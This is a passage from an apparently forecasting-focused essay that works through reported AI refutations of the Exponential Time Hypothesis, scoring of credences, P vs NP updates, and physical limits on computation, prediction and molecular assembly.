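Both companies published proofs in Lean, so reviewers mainly need to check whether the Lean statements match the usual meaning of ETH. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm than its paper, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n* (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*), but either algorithm would refute ETH.

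The most recent detailed account of the checks, Alkan (2026), *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, is from 7 November and reports that volunteers had run both proofs through independent checkers. Neither company had connected its own mathematical model of a computer to a standard one in Lean, but outside researchers did so between 2 and 5 November.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH in 1999, are organising a public examination with Williams. As of 7 November, the three reviewers had not given a verdict and still had to agree that the definitions were right and check the faster version in OpenAI's paper. They wrote that their involvement should not be taken as certification, and they asked OpenAI for all its raw data. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis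 del Tiempo Exponencial*.

Experts differ in how firmly they state the result. Impagliazzo said he was not completely certain of it. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, a November preprint, still wrote "if the reported bounds hold". Lance Fortnow had not checked the proof but thought it safe to assume that ETH had been refuted. He noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already written simpler proofs.

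The simpler proofs are particularly useful evidence because a specialist who rewrites the argument for human readers uses the ordinary meaning of 3-SAT, whereas two Lean proofs could share a misleading definition. As an illustration, a forecaster could reasonably put the chance that ETH is true at about 1%, and lower it further once the reviewers finish.

### Scoring the earlier credences

If the refutation stands, anyone who put a number on ETH can now be scored. The table compares Williams's 70% with three invented forecasters.

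| Credence in ETH | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (invented) | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% (Williams) | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 95% (invented) | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 99% (invented) | 0.98 | 4.61 |

Williams told AFP, in an interview published by The Standard (2026), that he was on record as a prominent sceptic and felt vindicated. He scored much better than a forecaster who had treated ETH as nearly certain, but his published probability still favoured ETH, so he scored worse on this question than a forecaster who gave it 50%. His 25% for SETH, which is false if ETH is false, scored well, at 0.06 on the Brier rule and 0.29 on the logarithmic one. On the two questions together, he scored slightly worse than a forecaster who gave each 50%.

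This is hardly any evidence that his probabilities were bad, since even calibrated forecasters are often wrong about claims they give 70%, and a single discovery settled both questions. The result is more useful as a warning about the 95% or 99% that other people implicitly gave ETH when they used it as a premise. Anthropic estimated that more than 800 papers had relied on ETH, according to GeekWeek. Most of those papers stated that their results depended on ETH, but a reader who repeats such a result as a limit on AI without that condition is in effect treating ETH as certain.

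Alkan quotes Impagliazzo as saying that most researchers thought stricter versions of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would be disproved first.

### What did not change

In 1990, before ETH, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed a weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which has not been refuted. It holds that no algorithm solves satisfiability in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, where L is the length of the formula and ε is any fixed number above zero. An algorithm that took 2^(L^0.99) steps would refute it. The new algorithms divide the exponent by roughly √log *n*, which grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, so the saving is too small to refute the hypothesis.

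*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can recover many results that depended on ETH by using the older Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) instead. The usual method is to translate 3-SAT into another problem and measure how much longer the translation is than the original formula. If the translation's length is at most the square of the formula's length, for instance, the exponent for the new problem can't be much below the square root of its size. The argument works with either hypothesis, but SH gives a slightly smaller exponent.

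| Problem of size *n* | ETH ruled out exponents that grow more slowly than | The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out, for example |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | n | n^0.99 |
| Shortest tour through points on a plane | n^(1/2) | n^0.49 |
| Placing the fewest guards to watch over a terrain | n^(1/3) | n^0.33 |

The weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis can't separate running times whose exponents differ only by a logarithmic factor. For example, one problem is to find *k* mutually connected points in a k-by-k grid, with one point from each row. ETH implies that the exponent must grow at least as fast as *k* log *k*, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis leaves open an exponent proportional to *k*. Molter recovers some of the sharper results from a different conjecture, about how hard it is to find groups of connected points in a network.

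ETH had seemed well supported partly because so many of the limits derived from it matched the best known algorithms. The Satisfiability Hypothesis implies almost the same limits, so the matches were good evidence that 3-SAT takes roughly exponential time, but poor evidence about whether the exponent grows like *n* or like *n* divided by a slowly growing logarithm. A forecaster who finds strong support for an exact claim should check whether a slightly weaker claim would explain the same evidence.

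The algorithms also don't help equally with all problems in NP. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that they offer nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose best known exact algorithm still takes roughly 2^n steps for *n* cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables for such a small saving to help.

#### No usable capability

The refutation changed even less in practice. Majdoddin calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones. For general 3-SAT, the estimate was 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, and his improvements lowered it to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). For formulas with only as many conditions as variables, he lowered it to about 2⁴²⁰.

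Using a simplified estimate of the running time, he also found that cleverer versions would bring no gain for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, whatever the constants. This result covers a class of methods that includes Anthropic's and all his own improvements. OpenAI's algorithm lies outside the class, but the main version in its paper tries every combination for formulas with fewer than 2^(1.09 × 10¹⁰) variables. Alkan cites a much lower outside estimate for OpenAI's checked bound, 10²³⁸⁹ variables, but nobody could store a formula of that size either.

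Suppose someone had claimed in 2025 that no agent could solve every 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables within a year, and had cited ETH as the reason. The refutation shows that the argument's first premise is false. The claim is still about as plausible as before, because the best guaranteed running time for formulas of that size is still around 2³⁸⁶ steps, or 10¹¹⁶. ETH was never a good reason for the claim, since it didn't specify the constant *c* or the formula size at which the limit begins to matter.

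Whether ETH is true also makes little difference for the formulas that people actually need to solve. Chip designers have long used programs that can handle some formulas with millions of variables, because those formulas have regularities that the hardest ones lack. These programs have worked while nearly everyone believed ETH, and refuting it would not make them any faster.

### Does the refutation make P = NP more likely?

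It should do so to some extent. If P = NP, ETH must be false, so the probability that both are the case is just the probability that P = NP. This gives

P(P = NP | ETH false) = P(P = NP) / P(ETH false)

With Williams's figures, the probability that P = NP, given that ETH is false, is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 67%. Someone who held those credences and learned only that ETH was false should have concluded that P probably equals NP. A more confident forecaster, who gave 1% to P = NP and 5% to the failure of ETH, would have had to raise the probability of P = NP to 20%.

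In fact, people learned more than that ETH is false. They learned that an AI had found an algorithm that is only just faster than exponential. Williams's figures leave 10% for the case in which ETH is false but P ≠ NP, so the odds after the discovery should be

0.20 × a : 0.10 × b

where *a* is the chance of a discovery like this one if P = NP, and *b* is its chance if ETH is false but P ≠ NP. The figure of 67% assumes that *a* and *b* are equal.

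| How many times larger *b* is than *a* | Probability that P = NP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 20 | 9% |

There are good reasons to think *b* is larger. If P = NP, there are algorithms at every speed between exponential and polynomial, and a powerful search might well have found one of the faster ones. But if 3-SAT is very nearly exponential, the only kind of algorithm anyone could find is one that barely beats the ETH bound. The method also seems to be limited. Majdoddin proved that one group of algorithms of this type can't run in time 2^(n^(1−c)) for any fixed *c* above zero. These algorithms can't refute even the Satisfiability Hypothesis, and a polynomial algorithm would have to be far faster than that.

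The history of testing whether numbers are prime is a reason not to increase *b* too much. In 1983 Leonard Adleman, Carl Pomerance and Robert Rumely published a test that ran in nearly polynomial time, and in 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time test by a different method. Impagliazzo also told AFP that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough. But the 1983 test was already far closer to polynomial time than the new algorithms are.

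A ratio of eight would leave Williams's 20% unchanged, and a ratio of four or 20 would be easy to defend. His figures also show the danger of assigning probabilities to two conjectures separately, without considering the possibilities between them. He had left only 10% for all running times strictly between polynomial and exponential. Now that ETH has apparently been refuted, a forecaster might instead assign, to use invented figures, 85% to the Satisfiability Hypothesis being true, 12% to its being false but P ≠ NP, and 3% to P = NP.

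In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news summaries, listed as a rumour a Washington Post story about companies speeding up encryption upgrades after warnings about an unpublished AI discovery. Even if the story is right, it would be little evidence that P = NP. Nobody has shown that breaking the usual encryption methods is NP-complete, so someone could find a fast way to break them even if P ≠ NP.

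### Other conjectures that AI systems settled in 2026

The ETH result came during a run of AI discoveries in mathematics. Five of the best-known claims concern very different questions, so a forecaster may struggle to use these discoveries to estimate how often experts' conjectures are wrong.

- **Unit distances.** Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May an OpenAI model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that a mathematician later showed that δ can be 0.014.
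- **ETH**, as described above.
- **Navier–Stokes.** These equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI announced a proof that they sometimes predict infinite speeds, which Scientific American notes are impossible in nature.
- **The Riemann hypothesis.** This conjecture of 1859 concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
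- **VP versus VNP.** This is a version of P versus NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the two classes differ. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes Anthropic's proof, and RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that OpenAI published a different one about six hours later.

| Result | Had experts expected it? | Checks reported |
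|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false | No | Independent mathematicians checked it and wrote a companion paper |
| ETH is false | Mostly no | Volunteers replayed two Lean proofs; reviewers had given no verdict by 7 November |
| Navier–Stokes solutions can reach infinite speed | Opinion was divided | OpenAI reports a Lean certificate |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Yes | Two Lean organisations certified both the statement and the proof |
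| VP and VNP differ | Yes | Lean accepted the proof; Anthropic said no human mathematician had checked it |

Experts were right about two of these and mostly wrong about two, but this doesn't mean that half of all conjectures are false, because the companies choose which problems to attempt and which results to announce, and journalists then favour the surprising ones. When OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in the summer, Willison (2026) remarked that it hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success.

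The list better shows why experts go wrong. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who says that most people who worked on the unit-distance problem shared Erdős's belief and concentrated on proving him right. The AI worked through approaches that a person might have dismissed. Eighty years without a counterexample were therefore weak evidence, and a forecaster should find out how hard people have tried to refute a conjecture before relying on it.

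P ≠ NP does well on this test, since programmers had strong commercial reasons to look for fast algorithms. The VP and VNP result also supports it slightly. Peter Bürgisser showed in 2000 that, under a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, a somewhat stronger version of P ≠ NP implies Valiant's conjecture. If a forecaster gave 78% to that stronger version and 95% to Valiant's conjecture, a proof of the conjecture raises the 78% to 0.78 / 0.95, or about 82%, which is a small increase because almost everyone expected the result.

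A question about when P versus NP will be settled must also specify what counts as settling it. Lean specialists certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis about a day after its release. Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each Millennium problem, requires publication in a journal and then at least two years of scrutiny. Whether P versus NP will be settled by the end of 2028 could therefore have opposite answers under Lean certification and the Clay Institute's rules.

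### Where credences about mathematics come from

Ordinary probability theory does not allow a credence of 80% in P ≠ NP. It assumes that people already know every logical consequence of their beliefs, so any statement that follows from the axioms must have a probability of 1. Real mathematicians and computers have limited time to work out those consequences.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a theory for reasoners of this kind in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on a given day is the probability assigned to the statement. The traders are all computer programs that can choose their trades in polynomial time. As they trade, a slow process keeps publishing new proofs. The prices meet the standard for logical induction if no trader can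 make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that sets such prices. Each day, it combines a growing list of traders into a single trader, whose trades depend on the prices, and then looks for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. Over time, the prices come to reflect any pattern that a trader could profit from. For example, if nobody can quickly predict a distant digit of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents, although the digit is fixed. The price of a true statement can also rise well before anyone proves it.

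The same idea explains why credences in related conjectures have to be consistent. Suppose a market priced "P = NP" at 20 cents and "ETH is false" at 15. A trader could sell a share in the first and buy one in the second, keeping 5 cents. If P = NP, then ETH is false, so the purchased share pays the dollar owed on the sold one. If P ≠ NP, the trader owes nothing. The trader makes at least 5 cents either way, and traders would keep doing this until the prices changed.

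Logical induction doesn't provide a probability for P ≠ NP today. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and its algorithm is far too slow to run in practice. If ETH is false, a logical inductor could also assign it a high probability for many years before it is refuted, as long as no trader could reliably profit from such mistakes.

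## Limits stated as numbers: computation, energy and prediction

A conjecture such as P ≠ NP is either true or false, so a forecaster can express an opinion of it as a single probability. Many limits on computing and prediction are quantities, such as the minimum heat a computer must release for each bit it erases. A forecaster can be 99.99% confident that such a limit holds without knowing how much machines could still improve, because present ones might be a factor of 10 or a factor of 10³⁰ from the limit.

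The useful quantity to estimate is headroom, the gap between present performance and a limit, usually measured in factors of ten. A machine 1,000 times less efficient than the best possible one has three factors of ten of headroom. Nobody knows exactly how good the best possible machine would be, so a forecaster needs a probability distribution over possible amounts of headroom.

### The least heat for erasing a bit

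Landauer's principle, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, follows from the rule that total entropy cannot fall. A system with W equally likely states has entropy k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two states. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, which leaves one state and lowers the bit's entropy from k ln 2 to zero. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so

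Q ≥ kT ln 2

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), gives the same argument in terms of information. The laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into one, so the information in an erased bit must move into the random motion of molecules.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts at 310 kelvin. At that temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, kT ln 2, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts allows at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. The same limit applies to any computer with that power and temperature.

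Cooling a computer lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but running the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves. At 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, the minimum is about one-seventieth of its room-temperature value. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to a warm room, which brings the total back to the room-temperature minimum. The total would be lower only somewhere naturally cold, such as deep space.

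In September 2026, physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem published a result on storing a bit in a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor, which can rest in either of two places a few nanometres apart. They estimate that the device operates at about five times Landauer's limit at 4.2 kelvin. Including cooling, the total would be five times the room-temperature limit with a perfect refrigerator, and real refrigerators need far more power. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* reports that the physicists measured energy losses while shaking the whirlpool continuously, then used simulations to estimate the energy an actual erasure would take. One of the three reviewers opposed the final version because they thought the physicists had inferred the work rather than measured it.

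### Computers that do not erase

In the 1950s John von Neumann guessed that every logical operation had to release kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer found that this holds only for operations that lose information. AND loses information because an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs, but NOT loses none because its output determines its input.

Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation with operations that lose no information. One such operation, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and both inputs remain. Leftover bits build up during the calculation, but the computer can copy out the answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns them to their starting values without erasing them. Using Landauer's principle to cap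 all computing is therefore a case of premise failure, since a computer doesn't have to erase bits at every step.

Such a computer is hard to build. An ordinary chip switches its voltages abruptly and turns the energy into heat. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers them gradually, so that most of the energy can flow back to the power supply. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for converting ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, points out that the electric charge has no path back unless the circuit also undoes its calculation. Losing a bit in such a circuit therefore wastes the full energy of a switch, far more than kT ln 2. The extra wiring and backward steps also add overhead. Energy per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed, so cutting it a thousandfold means running about 1,000 times slower and needing about 1,000 times as many circuits to do the same work in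 the same time.

The London company Vaire Computing tested a reversible chip called Ice River in August 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it drew about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. In May, Kahn (2025) had reported in Fortune the company's claim that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations, which nobody had independently verified. The 30% and 50% figures may describe different circuits. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. If the factor is the energy a normal circuit would use divided by the energy the reversible circuit draws, the savings are about 44% and 29%.

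Vaire's engineers deliberately kept Ice River's logic simple. The company told eeNews Europe that its second chip is meant to compete on performance and size as well as power. *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (t3n, September 2026) still called the component promising and said further demonstrators had to follow.

A saving of 30% is only about 0.15 orders of magnitude. Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the limit, though they need refrigeration. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2019 adder that lost 24 kT per junction, about 35 times the limit of kT ln 2. These experiments support a high probability that reversible computing is possible, and a much lower one that it will be cheap and fast enough to replace ordinary chips within, say, 20 years.

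### How fast a kilogram could compute

Lloyd also asked how many operations a second physics would allow a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. He relied on a theorem from Margolus and Levitin's *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998). Under this theorem, a quantum system takes at least h/4E to reach a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from its starting state, where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy.

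The proof is short.

1. Let pₙ be the probability of finding the system with energy Eₙ, counted from the lowest possible energy. After a time t, the overlap between the new state and the old one is S = Σ pₙ e^(−2πiEₙt/h). The two states are completely distinguishable when S is zero.
2. For every x that is zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).
3. Put x = 2πEₙt/h, multiply by pₙ and add up the terms. The result is Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S, where Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of S.
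4. When S is zero, both parts are zero, so 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h. Therefore t ≥ h/4E.

A system that flips back and forth between two states can reach the Margolus-Levitin speed limit, but one that passes through a long series of different states can go only half as fast, at about 3 × 10³³ states a second for each joule. Physicists still treat the theorem behind this limit as fundamental, and *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all the systems that reach it.

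By Einstein's E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Dividing that energy by h/4, where h is Planck's constant, gives Lloyd's limit of 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a one-kilogram computer. Splitting the energy among many processors makes each one slower and leaves the total the same. A computer could reach the limit only by using all the energy in its mass for logic, whereas a real laptop uses a tiny fraction. Lloyd warned that computers might never reach such limits.

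Other assumptions give much lower limits. Rodolfo Gambini, Rafael Porto and Jorge Pullin accounted for gravity in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* and got a bound 1,000 times lower for computers that work in parallel and a billion times lower for those that do one step at a time. For a more realistic machine that stores its bits in atomic nuclei, the Margolus–Levitin theorem gives a limit of about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

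#### Jordan's objection

Lloyd's ceiling also rests on the assumption that every operation takes the computer to a new, completely distinguishable state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer for which this is false.

Jordan's computer has a clock made of a row of bits, only one of which is a 1. Each time the 1 moves along the row, the computer carries out the next operation. In quantum mechanics the 1 can be in many places at once, and Jordan starts it as a wave spread over a stretch of the row as long as the whole calculation. He adds idle steps before and after the real ones, so that none of the calculation is done at the start and all of it is done at the end. The computer passes through only about three completely distinguishable states, whether the calculation has 1,000 operations or a billion.

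A broad wave also has very little energy. For a calculation of G operations, the energy is proportional to 1/G² and the speed to 1/G, so the number of operations per second per unit of energy is proportional to G. The operations always happen in the right order, although nobody could say which one the computer was performing at a given moment. In one worked example, reading the result at the end gives the completed answer with a probability of at least 88%.

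Jordan did not show that computers can be arbitrarily fast. In this design, longer calculations run more slowly, although their energy falls even faster than their speed. Raising the speed without limit at a fixed energy would take ever stronger forces between the bits, and he left open whether another design could avoid this. He also didn't know whether such a computer could correct errors caused by noise. He thinks unlimited speed is unlikely, and that limits on how tightly bits can pack together and how fast signals travel between them may restore a ceiling. For example, light takes about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to travel between atoms 0.2 nanometres apart. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepts his point that energy alone does not determine the speed of computing.

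A forecaster can therefore be almost certain of the theorem but less confident that no kilogram of matter can exceed Lloyd's figure. This difference has little effect on forecasts because the figure is so far above what current hardware can do. A present AI processor carries out around 10¹⁶ simple operations a second, which is between 34 and 35 factors of ten below the limit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grew about 1.5 times a year over six decades. At that rate, reaching the limit would take about 200 years.

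### Nearer ceilings

Present chip technology will reach its limit much sooner. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the best energy efficiency that chips made of ordinary silicon transistors could reach. They added up the least energy needed to switch the transistors, charge the wires and make up for leaking current. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times (2.3 factors of ten) better than processors of the time. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 each year, chips would reach this limit in about 13 years. The estimate needs a wide margin of error because it depends on judgements about how engineers build chips as well as on a law of physics.

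Reaching the limit on transistors wouldn't stop AI from improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about 11-fold a year, by multiplying yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms. Without the hardware gains, it would still grow 7.5-fold a year for as long as the other two continued. Neither can continue forever, but a limit on transistors is no reason to expect them to stop.

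In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) considers where an AI that keeps improving itself might level off. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to gain knowledge, would lose some unbalanced games and might face prediction problems it could not solve. Before reaching that point, an AI could run short of energy and matter, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. The best silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best neural network may be far below what a different kind of algorithm could do with the same computing power. Training data may lack knowledge that people never put into words. Self-improvement could also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

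Ord complains that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes assume it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself. The nearest limit usually matters most for a forecast, but it is also the easiest to get around. Replacing silicon chips or neural networks would remove the limits specific to them, and a superintelligence might be good at finding replacements. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit would still apply to any replacement.

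### Is the brain close to the limit?

If the brain is already about as efficient as physics allows, a superintelligence could not run human-level thought on much less energy. Jake Cannell, an engineer, argued in a January 2022 post on the forum LessWrong that the brain is close to the efficiency limit for computers that erase bits. He later used this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that AI could quickly improve by many factors of ten.

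A simple calculation seems to refute him. Signals cross the brain's synapses, the junctions between neurons, perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ times a second. Landauer's limit allows 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, which is at least seven million for each signal.

Cannell had already argued that kT ln 2 is the wrong unit. A switch operating at that minimum energy makes constant errors, and he estimated that a reliable one needs about an electronvolt, some 50 times more. He also treated a synapse's response as a calculation with several digits of precision, which takes many switching operations. Finally, he argued that moving a bit along a wire takes a minimum amount of energy per nanometre, and that the brain uses much of its energy this way.

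In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a $250 prize on LessWrong for checking Cannell's physics. The awards he announced in July went mainly to critics, who focused on the wires because no physical law sets a minimum energy loss per nanometre. Light in a good optical fibre, for example, travels about 15 kilometres before losing half its energy. A defender of Cannell can reply that nobody could pack optical fibres as tightly as nerve fibres, but that is an engineering argument about one kind of machine.

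The contest is a good reason to reject the claim that physics forbids a much more efficient brain. It is weaker evidence that anyone can build one, since a machine can be far from every physical limit and still be hard to improve. Even if Cannell's claim were true, an AI would have plenty of room to outperform people, because a data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains.

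### Predicting chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. An initial error ε becomes ε e^(λt) after a time t, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest one the user can tolerate, δ. Setting ε e^(λt) equal to δ and solving for t gives the horizon:

t = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

Ganguly uses the same formula, with an extra constant that depends on the system. Prediction time grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so each added day requires multiplying the accuracy by a fixed factor. Errors double in a time of (ln 2)/λ, so measuring the starting state 1,000 times more accurately adds ln 1,000 / ln 2, or about ten, doubling times. If errors double every two days, this extends the prediction by about 20 days. If the only way to improve accuracy is to average independent measurements,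 a 1,000-fold improvement takes a million times as many measurements.

The formula sets no final limit, since better measurements always buy some extra time. The traditional two-week limit on weather forecasts is a stronger claim, and it needs another assumption, that smaller disturbances grow faster. Edward Lorenz worked out the consequences in 1969. Suppose instruments start to see features half as large as before. The forecast improves by the time an error takes to spread from the new smallest features to the old ones, and this time gets shorter at each halving. In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving buys 0.63 times as much as the one before, so the total can never exceed

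1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7

times the first gain. If the largest weather systems contribute five days, to take an illustrative figure, even perfect instruments could not push the horizon past about two weeks.

In Vonich and Hakim's recent month-long runs with the machine-learning model GraphCast, longer forecasts needed more precise starting conditions, as they would if λ were constant. Vonich and Hakim disagree with Hassanzadeh and colleagues about whether the real atmosphere behaves like GraphCast, and an experiment inside the model cannot settle that.

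Either way, there is little room for improvement. The best AI forecasts in Hassanzadeh and colleagues' tests reached about nine days. Fourteen days is about 1.6 times that, and Vonich and Hakim's 27.5 days is about three times. As an invented example, a forecaster might give 60% to a final limit below three weeks, 30% to one between three and five weeks, and 10% to a longer one.

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but objects to using them as evidence that AI will not go far beyond people, because nothing shows that people are close to those limits. Weather is one of the few subjects where we can measure how close human forecasts are to the limit. For wars or markets, nobody knows λ, the rate at which errors grow, or even whether a single rate applies. An agent might also work around these limits by preparing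 for several outcomes, or by influencing the system with small pushes and correcting them as it goes, which requires only short forecasts.

### A distribution over headroom

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, which can be used to estimate how much more energy-efficient than today's best AI chips any computer could be. At room temperature, a joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. If each simple operation has to erase 350 bits, the ceiling is 10¹⁸ operations per joule. That is 100,000 times the efficiency of present chips, assuming they manage 10¹³ operations per joule.

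The forecaster first ignores that ceiling and asks where all the other obstacles, such as wires, materials and manufacturing, would stop progress. The first column of percentages in the table gives invented answers, which are highest between two and three factors of ten, near the estimate for silicon transistors.

| Headroom in factors of ten | Other obstacles only | With a certain ceiling at 5 | With a 20% chance that the ceiling fails |
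|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 to 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 to 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 to 4 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 to 5 | 10% | 25% | 22% |
| 5 to 7 | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Over 7 | 5% | 0% | 1% |

If the ceiling is certain, headroom can't exceed five factors of ten. The 15% probability assigned to higher values moves to exactly five, because in those cases the ceiling stops progress. Deleting the 15% and scaling up the other rows would wrongly raise the probability of headroom below one factor of ten, even though the ceiling is no evidence for that.

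The ceiling in this example could fail if reversible computing becomes practical or if operations need to erase fewer than 350 bits. The chance of failure is 20%, but the other obstacles would still leave only a 15% chance of exceeding five, so the probability above five is 0.2 × 15%, or 3%. The last column is 80% of the column that treats the ceiling as certain plus 20% of the column without a ceiling.

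The doubt leaves the median improvement unchanged at about 2.8 factors of ten, or 600-fold, but it greatly raises the average. Using the middle of each range, and eight factors of ten for the last row, the average rises from about 19,000-fold if the ceiling is certain to about a million-fold with the doubt included. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 1% probability in the last row, so a forecaster who needs the average should focus mostly on that row. One who needs the median can almost ignore Landauer's limit and study wires and transistors.

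## Engineering limits without a theorem: general molecular assembly

Landauer's principle gives forecasters an equation for estimating how efficient computers could become. They have nothing similar for general molecular assembly, in which a machine would build a very wide range of objects molecule by molecule. Scientists and engineers have argued since the 1980s about whether such a machine could work, and a forecaster has to weigh their judgements.

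### What Drexler proposed

Chemists usually make a compound by mixing molecules in a fluid, where they collide at random. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed that a machine should instead hold a reactive molecule and press it against one chosen spot, so that it touches only one of the many places where it might react. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis and described it most fully in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*.

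A diagram in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, shows how a molecular assembler might add one carbon atom to an object.

1. A tool holds the carbon atom at its tip by a double bond.
2. The tool pushes the atom into a strained double bond on the object, and the atom attaches itself there.
3. The tool turns through 90 degrees, which breaks one of the two bonds between the tool and the atom.
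4. The tool pulls away. This breaks the other bond and leaves the atom behind.

The rest of the design resembles an ordinary factory. Conveyors carry molecules through a sealed vacuum, computers control the arms, and larger arms join small blocks into bigger ones. The moving parts are made of stiff, diamond-like solids. Supporters call such a factory a productive nanosystem. It could make objects large enough to see, including more factories.

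According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that investigated the subject, Drexler claimed that each device would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres and perform over a million operations a second, and that a factory would make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, the factory needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. People could not build that many one at a time, so the plan depends on machines that make more machines.

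*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes Drexler's simplest design for a molecular assembler, which has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms and would fit in a cube 100 nanometres wide. It could tolerate one error per 100 million operations. If each operation placed one atom, about 82% of its copies would then contain no errors. Drexler expects mature systems to make only one error per 10¹⁵ operations.

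### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow carbon molecules. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), he asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive and answered "never". Finney (2001) posted the central passages to a mailing list.

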